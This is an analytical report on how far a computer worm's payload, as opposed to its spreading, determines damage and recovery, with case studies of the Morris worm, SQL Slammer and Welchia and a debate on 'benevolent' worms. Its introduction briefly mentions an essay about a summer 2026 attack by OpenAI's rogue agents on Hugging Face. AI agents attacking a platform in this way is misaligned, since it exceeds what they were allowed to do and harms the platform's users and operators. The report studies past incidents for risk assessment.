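# How far the payload of a computer worm determines the damage it does

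## What a payload is and how worm damage is counted

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without a host file. Worms became widely known in November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one that halted thousands of American computers. Individual hackers released worms regularly between 1998 and 2005. In 2017, North Korea released WannaCry and Russia released NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, judge that these two were plausibly the most costly cyberattacks ever.

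A worm's payload is the part that acts on an infected machine for some purpose other than spreading, such as putting a slogan on a website or wiping the disk. In a textbook chapter on the structure of worms, Szor (2005) describes the payload as optional but common.

This report tests the claim that a worm's payload, more than its spreading, determines how much damage it does and how well its victims recover. The claim matters because it affects how much reassurance we can take from past worms. Some infected millions of machines, and the internet survived every one. If it survived because the worms' writers chose mild payloads, included none, or botched the ones they wrote, then the recoveries are evidence about those particular writers, but poor evidence about what would happen if someone with an equally good way of spreading wanted to destroy things. If it survived because defenders were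 quick and systems were tough, the recoveries are reassuring about more destructive worms too.

The Foundation for American Innovation's 2026 essay *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* treats the Morris worm as a lucky break because it was a domestic accident that let American institutions prepare for later malicious attacks. The essay recommends expecting, and even welcoming, incidents like the summer 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This advice is sound only if victims can keep recovering from such incidents. The Morris worm had no payload, so it doesn't show that victims could recover from an attack that carries one.

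In a magazine column, Garfinkel (2003) called the payloads of Code Red, Nimda, Klez and Slammer duds. All four worms had disabled computers across the internet, and each had enough control over the machines it infected to wreck them, but none did. He guessed that a determined enemy with a nasty payload could do a hundred billion dollars of damage, though he didn't explain how he reached that figure.

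### The parts of a worm

A worm has to find other machines, get into them, and leave a running copy of itself behind. Some worms find targets by trying network addresses at random, while others read lists already on the machine, such as an email address book. To get in, a worm exploits a software flaw or relies on a person to open an attachment. The new copy may start at once or wait for the user to do something. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) shows that this difference alone can determine whether a worm spreads in hours or takes days or weeks.

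They also distinguish worms from viruses, which infect files that don't move on their own and so usually need a user's help to spread. They admit that the distinction is blurred. Email worms such as Melissa and ILOVEYOU also needed a user's click, but most writers still call them worms.

How a worm finds machines, enters them and copies itself onto them determines its reach, the number of machines it infects. Its reach can't exceed the number of machines with the flaw it exploits. Code Red, which attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, infected about 360,000 machines. Roughly 10 million machines were running that software, but the 360,000 may have been essentially all the vulnerable ones that Code Red could contact from the public internet.

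Weaver and colleagues treat a worm's means of transport, its way of starting up and its payload as independent of one another. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) had made the same point from the attacker's side, noting that whoever controls many captured machines can use them to flood other sites with traffic, steal information or corrupt it. So a worm with a harmless payload could have carried a harmful one and spread about as far. The parts are independent in the code but less so in their effects, because a payload that stops a machine from starting also stops it from passing the worm on.

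### Kinds of payload

The taxonomy has thirteen classes of payload, several of which are variations on one idea (three concern renting out captured machines or relaying through them). It has no separate class for defacement, which *Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms* (Paxson, 2005) gives as the payload of the first Code Red. A shorter list arranged by what the victim has to fix is more useful for judging damage.

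| Payload | Example | What the victim has to put right |
|---|---|---|
| None, or one that does not work | Morris worm, Slammer | Remove the worm and close the hole |
| Defacement | Code Red | The same, and restore the web page |
| Remote control | Code Red II, which left a back door open to anyone with a web browser | The same, and find out what strangers did with the machine |
| Flooding other sites | Yaha, aimed at Pakistani government websites | Little on the infected machine; the flooded site bears the loss |
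| Theft | SirCam, which mailed out random files and so leaked documents by accident | Nothing brings a leaked document back |
| Encryption | WannaCry | Obtain the key, or restore the files from a copy |
| Wiping | Klez, which carried a time-delayed eraser | Restore everything from a copy kept elsewhere |
| Hardware damage | Chernobyl, a virus that overwrote the chip a computer needs to start | Replace the part |

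A data-damaging worm is one that encrypts, wipes or corrupts data. Ransomware encrypts data and offers the key for money, while a wiper irreversibly makes data or systems unusable. Ransomware worms were still an idea when Weaver and colleagues wrote. They mention encryption for extortion as a possibility and cite a 1996 paper that had proposed it.

In their account, the most common payload by far is none at all or one that fails to work. They give no count, but they explain that a worm with a mistake in its spreading code usually fails to spread, so nobody hears of it, while a worm with a mistake in its payload spreads just as well. The worms that became famous therefore had spreading code that worked, but their payloads may not have. Some of them did little damage for this reason, whatever their writers intended.

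Garfinkel's label "duds" needs some correction. Code Red's payload worked. It defaced websites and included a tool for flooding a target with traffic, though neither did much lasting harm to the infected machines. Klez carried code to erase data, according to the taxonomy, so its payload counts as harmful even if Garfinkel was right that it did little harm. His claim that no worm had yet deployed a payload that did significant damage was a judgment about the amount of damage, and nobody had good figures for that in 2003.

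Some payloads act only under certain conditions. Code Red defaced a site only if the machine's language was set to English, as Paxson notes. Klez's payload was triggered by the date. Weaver and colleagues describe a "coercive" payload, which does no damage unless somebody disturbs the worm, so the owner must either live with it or risk a catastrophe by removing it. Conditional payloads make damage harder to count because, when the condition is not met, a worm may do less harm than it could have done.

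The taxonomy pairs its payloads with eight motives: curiosity, pride and the wish for power, commercial advantage, extortion and other crime, random protest by a disturbed individual, political protest, terrorism, and war between states. Attackers with different motives want different payloads. For instance, an extortionist needs the victim's files to be recoverable in exchange for payment, while a state at war doesn't need them to be recoverable at all.

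### Where the harm comes from

Even a worm with no payload costs money, because its copies fill network links and take up processor time, as those of the Morris worm and Slammer did. This spreading harms people whether or not their own machines are infected. Garfinkel compared worms to a burglar who breaks into every house on the block and steals nothing, and he thought spreading accounted for nearly all the damage they had done by 2003.

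Damage also comes from whatever the payload does and from the clean-up that follows every infection. Somebody has to find the infected machines, remove the worm, repair the flaw that let it in and check that it has not returned, and the machines may be out of use meanwhile. Clean-up takes longer if the payload has erased the disk, so part of its cost is due to the payload.

Halstead and Righetti reproduce a 2019 estimate by the insurance market Lloyd's of the damage from a hypothetical ransomware worm that encrypts about 30 million computers. In the mildest of three versions, the loss is $85 billion. Lost output and consumption make up $50 billion of that, clean-up $8 billion and ransoms $1 billion. The remaining $26 billion is indirect loss, passed on to other companies through supply chains. The ransoms are small because Lloyd's assumed that victims would recover only 4% of devices by paying.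 The figures are hypothetical, and Halstead and Righetti find parts of the calculation opaque. Still, ransoms make up just over 1% of the estimated damage, and most of the loss comes from people and companies being unable to work.

The sources of harm are hardest to separate in lost work, because the accounts record an idle day the same way whatever caused it. An office may stand idle because the network is jammed, the worm has encrypted the office's files, or the IT department has shut systems down as a precaution.

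### The Weaver and Paxson model

Published damage totals for the older worms are close to useless. Halstead and Righetti reviewed them and found that none came with a method or a calculation. At one congressional hearing in November 2003, speakers and sources put the damage from the Sobig worm at figures from $500 million to $30 billion. One source puts the damage from Melissa, an email worm of 1999, at more than $1 billion, while its author's plea agreement stipulated more than $80 million. Many of the early figures came from consultancies that kept their methods private and may have had reasons to want a large number.

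*A Worst-Case Worm* (2004), by Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, who also co-wrote the taxonomy, estimates how much damage one worm could plausibly do to the United States and shows each step of the calculation. Bekker's *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (2004) reports the assumptions. The attacker is a state that wants to do as much economic harm as it can, with skilled programmers, months to prepare and an unreported flaw in Windows. The payload corrupts files, wipes disks and, where it can, ruins the motherboard.

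The model starts from a simple product:

total damage = machines infected × damage per machine

The first factor is reach. The second is an average over all the infected machines, and it has four parts:

damage per machine = repair + (hours lost × value of an hour) + (chance of data loss × cost of that loss) + (chance of hardware loss × cost of that loss)

Repair is the cost of fixing the machine. The next term is the cost of the time its user cannot work. The last two terms are expected values. For example, if one machine in ten loses data worth $2,000, the average loss across all ten is $200. With the paper's baseline figures, the sum is as follows.

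| Term | Baseline | Per machine | Over 50 million machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | $20 | $20 | $1 billion |
| Working time | 16 hours at $35 | $560 | $28 billion |
| Data | 0.1 × $2,000 | $200 | $10 billion |
| Hardware | 0.1 × $2,600 | $260 | $13 billion |
| Total | | $1,040 | $52 billion |

The paper gives the cost of a hardware loss as $2,400 in its text and $2,600 in its table; the sum here uses the table's figure. Using the lower figure would reduce the total by $1 billion, which hardly matters given how rough the other inputs are. With more pessimistic settings, the paper's estimate rises to $103 billion.

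Lost time, at two working days (16 hours) per machine, makes up more than half of the baseline. Repair adds very little, and the $20 per machine looks low beside the $350 per device that Lloyd's allowed for clean-up fifteen years later. The payload's share is harder to separate out. Without a destructive payload there would be no data or hardware losses, but the lost time would also shrink, because removing a worm takes less time than rebuilding a machine.

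The estimated total is proportional to the number of infected machines, so the assumed 50 million matters as much as all the other assumptions combined. Weaver and Paxson supported it with the example of Blaster, a Windows worm of 2003. Eight million infected systems had contacted Microsoft's update service for the removal tool, even though Blaster appeared almost a month after Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw. A worm using an unknown flaw would meet no patched machines, so a larger number is reasonable, but making it six times larger is a guess. With eight million machines and the same cost for each, the total would be about $8.3 billion.

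Weaver and Paxson deliberately excluded secondary losses and follow-on effects, which they thought other people often inflated, and any effect on critical infrastructure. As Bradner (2004) pointed out in *Estimating the cost of a Windows Armageddon*, they also counted damage to home computers as zero. The formula has no term for stolen data or ransoms. It counts only infected machines, so it leaves out an uninfected office that loses a day to a jammed network. This is a serious gap for a worm that does its harm by spreading.

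All of these omissions lower the estimate. Stuart Staniford, who had worked with both men on earlier papers, took his name off this one because he thought the result was too low. Bradner reports that Staniford believed the damage could be "substantially larger".

Other people thought the estimate was too high. In *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Donelan (2004) said that some people rebuilt their Windows computers a few times a year anyway, and asked how much a worm would add if owners had already budgeted for that. This partly weakens the case for counting repair costs and some of the lost time. It doesn't apply to ruined hardware, or to lost data, because someone who plans to rebuild a machine copies the files off it first. Bradner's own answer was that half of $50 billion would still be a lot of money.

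Halstead and Righetti raise a better objection to their own extrapolations from WannaCry and NotPetya, and it applies to any model that multiplies infections by a fixed cost. Once a worm has infected a tenth of a company's computers, the company may have to shut down, and infecting the rest then adds much less damage. Clean-up also gets cheaper with scale, because a method that works on one million machines can be reused on the next million. A loss to one firm need not be a loss to the economy, because its customers may buy from a rival.

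The $52 billion estimate has errors in both directions, so it is best taken as an order of magnitude. The breakdown into terms is more useful than the total, because anyone who quotes a damage figure then has to state how many machines, how many hours and how much data it is based on.

### Total cost and recoverability

Two worms can cost the same but leave their victims in very different positions. At Weaver and Paxson's prices, a worm that idles a million machines for 16 hours each would cost $560 million, and its victims would be back to normal after two working days. A worm that only destroys data worth $2,000 on each of 280,000 machines would also cost $560 million, but the data may never be recovered.

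A worm's recoverability is how fully and how quickly its victims can return to their state before the infection, which a total in dollars does not show. Halstead and Righetti use this distinction to explain why they chose to study data-damaging worms. They argue that worms that harm only by generating traffic are less likely to do lasting damage and are probably quicker and easier to recover from. This is their judgment, and they give no measurements of recovery times. They add that a data-damaging worm can also jam networks, so its victims may have to deal with both problems.

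Theft fits badly into either measure. A company whose documents have leaked can have every machine running again by the afternoon and still not be back in its earlier state. Recovery from a payload that encrypts or wipes data depends heavily on whether the victim has a copy that the worm could not damage.

Weaver and Paxson's model uses a single number, one in ten, for the chance that an infected machine loses data. Their hypothetical worm is built to wipe disks, so this assumes that on nine machines in ten the payload fails, the owner has a copy elsewhere, or there was nothing of value to lose. Raising that chance to one in two, with everything else unchanged, increases the total damage from $52 billion to $92 billion and the number of machines that permanently lose data from 5 million to 25 million.

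## The Morris worm of 1988: no payload, and damage by accident

Because the Morris worm had no payload, all the harm it caused came from its spread and the work of removing it. Morris released it on the evening of 2 November 1988. It infected VAX and Sun-3 computers running Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system, getting in through flaws in their mail and user-lookup programs or by guessing passwords. At the time, the internet connected about 60,000 computers and mainly served researchers.

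### What the worm did on an infected machine

Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed the worm's code within days. On each new machine, the worm took the name of an ordinary system program, deleted its own files from the disk and kept running in memory. It then collected the names of other computers, tried to guess the passwords of the machine's users, and used what it had found to break into more machines.

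According to Eichin and Rochlis's *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989), the worm did not destroy data or try to, left no "time bombs" to go off later, and almost never gained an administrator's control of a machine. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* adds that it changed no existing files, planted no Trojan horses and did not send the passwords it guessed back to its author.

The closest thing the worm had to a payload was a routine meant to send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley after about one in fifteen infections, but because of a mistake in the code it never sent anything. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, suggested that Morris might have meant to monitor the worm's progress from that computer, or to throw suspicion on people at Berkeley.

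There is good evidence that the worm carried no payload. Spafford compared three reconstructions of its code, one of which compiled into a program almost identical to the original. Two people at MIT examined an infected machine the day after the release and confirmed that the worm had not modified any files on it. Spafford noted that an attacker could have released a harmless version to the world and a special version to a few chosen targets, and that nobody had coordinated a comparison of copies from different sites, but he thought this highly unlikely.

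### How reinfection overloaded machines

The worm disabled computers by infecting them over and over until they were overloaded with copies trying to spread, though no part of it was designed to disable them. Each new copy was supposed to check for a copy already running, and one of the two would then quit. But one copy in seven skipped the check, errors in the code made others immune to it, and even a copy due to quit first ran through a long round of password guessing. At the University of Utah, where Seeley recorded the evening's events, the worm reached the computer science department's main machine at 8:49 pm. By 10:06 pm the machine had hit its limit of 100 active processes and nobody could use it. An administrator killed the copies at 10:20, but new ones had overloaded the machine again by 10:41, and he shut it down eight minutes later.

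### What Morris intended

Morris released the worm deliberately, but it is disputed whether he meant to disable anything. The fullest account of his aims is in *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on his conviction. According to the court, he wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was by exploiting flaws he had found. The worm was supposed to spread widely, use little computing time and attract no attention. He included the check for existing copies because he knew that several copies would slow a machine down and eventually crash it. He made one copy in seven ignore the check because he feared that administrators would fake the signal telling a new copy to quit. But he badly underestimated how often the worm would revisit the same machine.

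The code supports Morris's account of his crime as a miscalculation, though a defendant has an obvious reason to give such an account. Spafford, writing before any trial, reasoned that an author who did not care about overloading machines would be unlikely to have written a mechanism to limit the number of copies. He concluded that the author did not understand how the program would grow.

Morris's behaviour that night also suggests that the damage was accidental. When he saw how fast the worm was multiplying, he called a friend at Harvard, and they sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop it. The message went out at 3:34 on Thursday morning, about ten and a half hours after the release, and was almost useless. The worm had disabled a mail relay on its route, and the message took two days to reach MIT.

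Morris released the worm from MIT to hide that it came from Cornell, and he designed it to be hard to find and analyse. Someone with a malicious plan would do this, but a demonstration would also need to be hidden from administrators, who would kill it if they noticed it.

Cornell's inquiry could not establish Morris's reasons, because he declined to be interviewed. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus*, the panel could only guess, and suggested the worm might be "the unfocused intellectual meanderings of a hacker" absorbed in his creation and heedless of its effects. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* reports that the panel rejected the idea that he had done the public a service. It denied that the release was "an heroic event", since people already knew that Unix had many security flaws.

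The criminal case did not settle whether Morris meant to cause damage. A jury convicted him under a law that punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby damages information or prevents authorized use, causing a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the whole offence, so the government had to prove that he meant to cause the loss as well as to break in. The Second Circuit ruled that the government needed to prove only that he meant to break in. It reasoned that the 1984 version of the law had specified a mental state twice, once for the access and once for the harm, and that Congress had rewritten the law in 1986 to specify it only for the access.

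Morris's conviction therefore doesn't show whether he wanted the computers to crash. In its summary of the facts, the court treated the overload as a mistake. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Spafford instead questioned whether the worm was finished. The code contained unused routines and room for many more components than it carried, so he inferred that the author had planned something more comprehensive and released the worm early. He wrote in 1988 that it was still unknown whether this worm or a later version was meant to do anything else. His question is fair, because a program that only spreads could be a complete demonstration or the first part of an attack. But nothing in the code suggests a planned destructive part, and the extra room could just as well have held versions of the worm for other makes of computer.

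Security experts later accepted Morris's account. Bellovin, interviewed for Computerwoche's *Where Is Robert Morris Now?*, says that Morris wanted people to take the internet's security problems seriously but miscalculated the worm's growth. In the same article, Spafford calls the penalty too harsh and suggests considering a pardon.

Morris had little reason to include a destructive payload, so its absence is not good evidence of restraint. Deleting files would not have helped to demonstrate weak security, and it would have exposed the worm. Some people suggested to Spafford that Morris had shown restraint in another way, because the worm made no special use of an administrator's password when it guessed one. Spafford found it hard to believe that Morris would have left out such an advantage if he had thought of it.

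### Recovery

Most sites had removed the worm within two days. Restarting a machine cleared it, because the worm was held in memory, but the machine would be reinfected within minutes unless someone had fixed the flaws the worm used. Berkeley's programmers published a first set of countermeasures by 5 am on Thursday, less than 12 hours after the worm's release, and repairs for all the flaws by that evening. Administrators then had to install the repairs and deal with weak passwords. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory made all its users choose new passwords.

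Many sites disconnected from the network, which protected them but cut them off from the repairs. The gateways between the military and research networks stayed shut for almost a day. Spafford reports that some sites had still not reconnected more than three weeks later.

Part of the work was finding out that the worm had no payload. Administrators feared that it was quietly altering files while they searched for a cure, and they could not rule this out by looking at an overloaded machine. It took the MIT team until Friday morning, a day and a half after the release, to understand enough of the code to call the worm harmless. The victims then knew they had nothing to restore, but victims of any unfamiliar worm have to investigate it in this way, whatever it turns out to contain.

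### How much it cost

The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers began as a guess. On the Thursday night, MIT staff told a television crew that the worm might have infected 10% of MIT's 2,000 machines, and reporters applied that percentage to the whole internet. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) that other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. It cited a Harvard researcher who had questioned users over the internet and estimated that between 1,000 and 3,000 machines were infected. According to an early message from Stanford, the worm had reached most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. If that was right, the bottom of the researcher's range looks too low.

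The same Harvard researcher estimated the total loss at between $100,000 and $10 million. GAO also reports losses of $72,500 at NASA's Ames Research Center and $100,000 at Livermore. If both figures are correct, the total must have been more than $100,000. The Second Circuit gave a range of $200 to more than $53,000 per installation but no total. A computer security industry association put the damage at about $96 million, which the Cornell panel called "grossly exaggerated" and "self-serving".

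Even without the $96 million, these figures put the damage per machine anywhere from $17 ($100,000 over 6,000 machines) to $10,000 ($10 million over 1,000). The sources agree more closely on what was lost. Ames and Livermore attributed their losses mainly to staff time, and GAO found that the worm's main effects were lost staff time and lost computing time. In Weaver and Paxson's formula, the Morris worm's damage consists of repair and lost hours, and the terms for data and hardware are zero.

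### What the same worm could have destroyed

People who had studied the worm saw at once that it could easily have done more damage. Eichin and Rochlis write that the MIT team decided to keep its reconstructed code private because anyone could have recompiled it with "a new, destructive line or two". Spafford wrote that the toll would have been considerably higher if the worm's author had coupled it with something destructive. Experts whom GAO consulted said that, with slight changes, the worm could have erased files on infected computers, or gone unnoticed for weeks while it altered the information in them.

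The worm could have erased files with little more than the access it already had. Unix normally lets an account delete only the files it has permission to change, and the worm rarely had an administrator's powers, so it could not have counted on wiping whole machines. But it did get into the accounts of users whose passwords it guessed, and *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reports that some sites found this method had quickly broken more than half of their passwords. At those sites, a destructive version could have deleted the work of about half the users, which would have been worse for them than losing the operating system, because they could reinstall that.

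Many computing centres copied their disks to tape, so their users could have got most of that work back. Eichin and Rochlis suggest that restoring from backups may take less effort than working out what an intruder has done. A site with a recent tape might have lost only a few days' work. But one of the first machines known to have caught the worm, at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, had no tape backups, according to Seeley. Its users could have lost everything the worm was able to delete.

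A worm that quietly altered files over several weeks would have been harder to recover from, because each new backup would have copied the altered files. But it would have taken more than a line or two of new code. The actual worm overloaded its hosts and was noticed within hours, so its author would first have had to correct the code that spread it. Spafford could think of several dozen people who could have written the program with fewer mistakes, though he trusted all of them not to.

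The size and variety of the network limited the harm any payload could have done. Eichin and Rochlis note that most machines on the internet were never in danger, because the worm could run on only two types. Ohio State escaped because all its known machines were of other types. GAO cites an estimate of just over half a million internet users in October 1988, or about eight per connected computer. If the worm had infected 6,000 computers and erased every user's files, which it lacked the privileges to do, about 50,000 people would have lost data. Most of them would have been researchers, and some would have lost years of work. Banks and the military's classified systems were not on the network, so they would have been unaffected.

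## SQL Slammer and Welchia: damage from spreading alone

By 2003, banks, airlines and emergency services relied on networks connected to the internet, so a worm with no payload could do harm far outside the universities. SQL Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server 2000, a database program, and in a smaller version built into many other products. Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier.

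### A worm in one packet

Slammer was only 376 bytes long, about a tenth the length of Code Red. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) explain in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the whole worm fitted into a single packet, the unit in which networks carry data. Its code repeatedly chose network addresses at random and sent a copy of itself to each. CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates responses to security incidents, confirms in *CERT Advisory CA-2003-04 MS-SQL Server Worm* (2003) that the worm had no other payload.

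Unlike Code Red, Slammer didn't have to open a connection to each machine and wait for an answer, so only network capacity limited how fast it could spread. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to the same team's earlier report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). Code Red infections had taken 37 minutes to double. Within ten minutes, Slammer had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet.

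The team recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. The true number was higher, because mistakes in the worm's random-number code limited each copy to contacting part of the internet, so some copies never reached the addresses the team was watching.

### How the traffic did harm

In the early phase, the average machine infected with Slammer sent about 4,000 packets a second, or roughly 13 megabits, and the fastest that Moore and colleagues observed sent 26,000 packets a second. One infected machine could usually send much more than its site's internet connection could carry, so it could cut off every computer there, including those that didn't run the database software. Some routers and switches also crashed under the load. Most of the disruption came from sites flooding themselves, and most of the companies that run the internet's main links stayed online.

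Slammer disabled the data-entry terminals of the 911 emergency service in Bellevue, Washington, and part of Bank of America's ATM network. It also interfered with elections and led airlines to cancel flights.

Within an hour, many sites had set their routers to discard Slammer's packets. Blocking them was unusually easy because they were simple to recognise and arrived through a network port that few sites needed for anything important. If the worm had used the port that carries web pages, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm did.

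The filters reduced the traffic, but by then Slammer had infected almost every machine it could. The infected servers kept their data because the worm had no code to destroy it, not because the defenders acted quickly. In an announcement by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, Nicholas Weaver, one of the team, said that a slightly larger version of the worm could have erased the machines' hard drives.

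### Restarting and patching

Like the Morris worm, Slammer ran only in memory, so restarting a machine removed it. A British government alert reprinted in AusCERT's *Serious Worm Activity update* (2003) advised administrators to "reboot and patch", and reminded them to download the patch first. Moore and colleagues calculated that at its peak rate the worm would try more than 90% of the internet's addresses in little over ten minutes, so a machine restarted without the patch would probably be reinfected almost at once.

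David Litchfield, who discovered the flaw and reported it to Microsoft, writes in *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer* (2010) that the patch worked every time. From his firm's security tests, he guessed that nine in ten SQL servers lacked the patch before Slammer and one in ten lacked it afterwards. *Laborious Updates Leave SQL Databases Unpatched* (Vaas, 2003) reports that the patches were so hard to install, or so poorly publicised, that some of Microsoft's own database administrators had not installed them.

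Many owners patched their servers over the weekend, but the worm came back on Monday when people switched on desktop computers that contained the smaller version of the software. Copies were still circulating in 2010, when Litchfield called them an annoyance at worst.

### The billion-dollar figure

The usual estimate of Slammer's cost, about $1 billion, comes from mi2g, a London security firm. *Group Estimates Slammer Damage at $1 Billion* (Bekker, 2003) reports that mi2g published the estimate five days after the worm's release, raising a lower figure it had given earlier that week. Neowin's *Counting the cost of Slammer* gives the firm's range as $950 million to $1.2 billion, all of it lost productivity. But mi2g's own chief executive said Slammer was "not as dire as many people think".

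The figure is probably much too high. Mi2g was one of the consultancies that kept their methods private, and Halstead and Righetti note that its data imply 46-fold growth in the damage from major attacks between 1999 and 2003. A survey of American organisations by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI found that damage grew by a factor of 1.6 over the same period. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if damage estimates from before 2005 were too high by a factor of ten or more, which would put Slammer's damage at $100 million or less. Dividing either total by the number of infected machines would be misleading, because much of the loss fell on people whose machines the worm never infected.

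### Who wrote Slammer, and why

Nobody has claimed responsibility for Slammer, and its code contains no signature or comments. Moore and colleagues could not find the first infected machine, and they judged the author's programming decent but unremarkable. Much of the code came from a demonstration that Litchfield gave at a security conference in 2002, where he warned that the flaw could lead to the next big worm. Litchfield later noticed two styles of programming in the worm and suggested that two people had worked on it. *So, Who Wrote the Slammer Worm?* (Naraine, 2008) reports that he hoped somebody might recognise the styles from other programs.

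Slammer's author may have only wanted to test how fast a worm could spread, which would not require a payload. But Slammer could not report back, so its author would have had to learn the results from the news and from researchers. Slammer also can't have been a good rehearsal for a second attack through the same flaw, because it prompted most owners to install the patch.

It may instead have been a display of skill. Halstead and Righetti tentatively place the author among the less skilled kinds of attacker, and other worm writers of the period seem to have wanted to prove themselves. The lack of a signature is only weak evidence against this, because a boast could have led to an arrest.

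A third possibility is that Slammer was an unfinished weapon. The mistakes in its random-number code would fit a worm released in a hurry or too early. But if Weaver is right that erasing data would have needed only a slightly larger program, an author who wanted to do that had little code left to write. And someone who wanted to use the machines later is unlikely to have written a worm that disappeared on restart and drew attention by jamming the network.

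The jamming could also have been the aim. Moore and colleagues point out that any worm built this simply would flood networks unless its author deliberately held it back, so the flood doesn't prove the author wanted one. It does suggest the author either didn't foresee the disruption or didn't mind it. SDSC announced that the analysis had found no intent to harm the infected machines, but this leaves open what the author intended for everyone else, so Slammer is weak evidence of restraint.

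### Welchia, the worm that installed a patch

A week after Blaster appeared in August 2003, a second worm, Welchia, also known as Nachi, began spreading through the same Windows flaw. Welchia removed Blaster from the machines it infected, installed Microsoft's patch, and then scanned for more machines.

Welchia's search for new machines generated enough traffic to jam networks. On 18 August 2003, it entered the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, which the US Navy was building to connect its shore-based operations. According to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003), the worm nearly halted web services on 50,000 computers.

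Accounts of the severity differ. Weaver (2003), in a message to the Bugtraq security mailing list, passed on a report that three-quarters of the network was unusable. Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) quotes a spokesman for EDS, the contractor running the network, who mentioned only "intermittent problems" in connecting to outside networks. It adds that many users lost email and internet access but could still use the programs on their own computers. According to IT World Canada, the Navy said that the worm had reached only the unclassified part of the network and that earlier statements about taking the network offline were wrong. The Navy had contained the worm by the next day.

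Welchia did more harm than Blaster to some organisations. Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) reports that most federal agencies avoided serious disruption from Blaster by patching as many machines as they could, but Welchia arrived before they had finished and disrupted several agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs coped with Blaster, but Nextgov's *In need of a quick fix* (2003) reports that its network could not stem Welchia's traffic. The cash machine maker Diebold later said that Welchia had also infected Windows-based cash machines at two financial institutions.

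Welchia's author may have meant to do good or to keep rivals out, since the payload would have suited either aim. A reader of Schneier's blog post on the subject (discussed below) pointed out that malicious worms also patch holes and remove other worms, because their authors don't want competition.

### The debate on "good" worms

The idea of a useful self-copying program is much older than Welchia. Fred Cohen, who produced an early mathematical definition of a computer virus, argued that viruses could do useful work. He offered $1,000 for the first clearly useful one, and had not paid it when Computer Knowledge's *Are There Good Viruses?* was written. One of his proposals was a maintenance program that would copy itself around a network and delete temporary files. It would enter a machine only if the administrator had left a file there as an invitation.

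The fullest reply is *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, a 1994 conference paper by the virus researcher Vesselin Bontchev. He asked members of an online forum why they disliked the idea of beneficial viruses, and sorted their answers into technical, ethical and psychological objections. Several of these later applied to Welchia. An author who releases a virus can't control where it goes or test it on every machine it will reach, and can't easily recall it to fix a mistake. The virus uses other people's computers and changes their data without permission. A program that doesn't copy itself could usually do the same useful task with less risk.

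Even a mild virus can cause its victim unexpected problems. Bontchev describes a lawyer with poor sight who used software that enlarged on-screen text. After a relatively harmless virus infected the lawyer's computer, the software's maker refused to give any support until the virus was gone.

Bontchev also thought that deliberate destruction accounted for only a minor part of the damage viruses had done, and that most of it was the time and money people spent removing them. This can be true even if the payload matters most, because he was describing the total from all viruses, many of which only displayed a message or did nothing noticeable. A destructive payload can cause a small share of that total and still be much worse for each person it hits.

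He did accept one kind of self-copying program, which would enter a computer only when invited and only after each side had proved its identity to the other cryptographically. His most practical example was anti-virus software that checks each computer as it joins a company's network and offers to update it. WeLiveSecurity's *The Good Virus* (2011) says this is more or less how anti-virus updates came to work. The two men disagreed partly about what the word "virus" meant, since Cohen's definition was broad enough to include such an updater, though few other people would call it a virus.

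Welchia installed itself without users' consent, and the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that no payload could have made up for that. In *Benevolent Worms* (2008), he says that good software distribution lets people choose what to install, adapts to each machine, and makes it easy to stop or undo an installation and to know what is installed where. A successful worm runs without consent and keeps going until something halts it. Any change that gives users more control therefore makes a worm worse at spreading, and the reverse is also true. He concludes that "viral propagation mechanisms are inherently bad", whatever they carry.

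The Navy's experience supports his point about consent. Its staff had been testing Microsoft's patch and were about to install it when Welchia struck. Captain Chris Christopher, a Navy official, said of this caution, "Usually, it rewards you; sometimes it penalizes you." Organisations test patches because a patch can break the programs they depend on, and a worm that installs a patch right away prevents them from deciding for themselves whether it is safe to install.

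The best reply came from Ryan, a commenter on Schneier's post, who argued that a benevolent worm gets in through the same hole as a malicious one and so infects only machines that the malicious worm would have infected anyway. In Ryan's view, the benevolent worm would at worst make no difference, and it might protect some machines until their owners could patch them properly. Another commenter, Dave C., answered the point about consent by comparing an unpatched computer on a public network to a fire that its owner won't let the fire brigade put out. He thought society could override the owner's wishes when the harm to everyone else was large enough.

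A worm's traffic also harms the neighbours of the machines it infects, and organisations that had coped with Blaster struggled with Welchia. This weakens Ryan's argument, because the worst case is worse than no difference. A benevolent worm could spread more slowly to reduce the traffic, but it would protect fewer machines before the malicious one arrived, and Ryan conceded that it might be too slow to help. Dave C.'s argument is stronger for a machine that is already attacking others than for one whose owner is testing a patch. Even then, Welchia's author could not control where it went, whereas a fire brigade can choose which building to enter.

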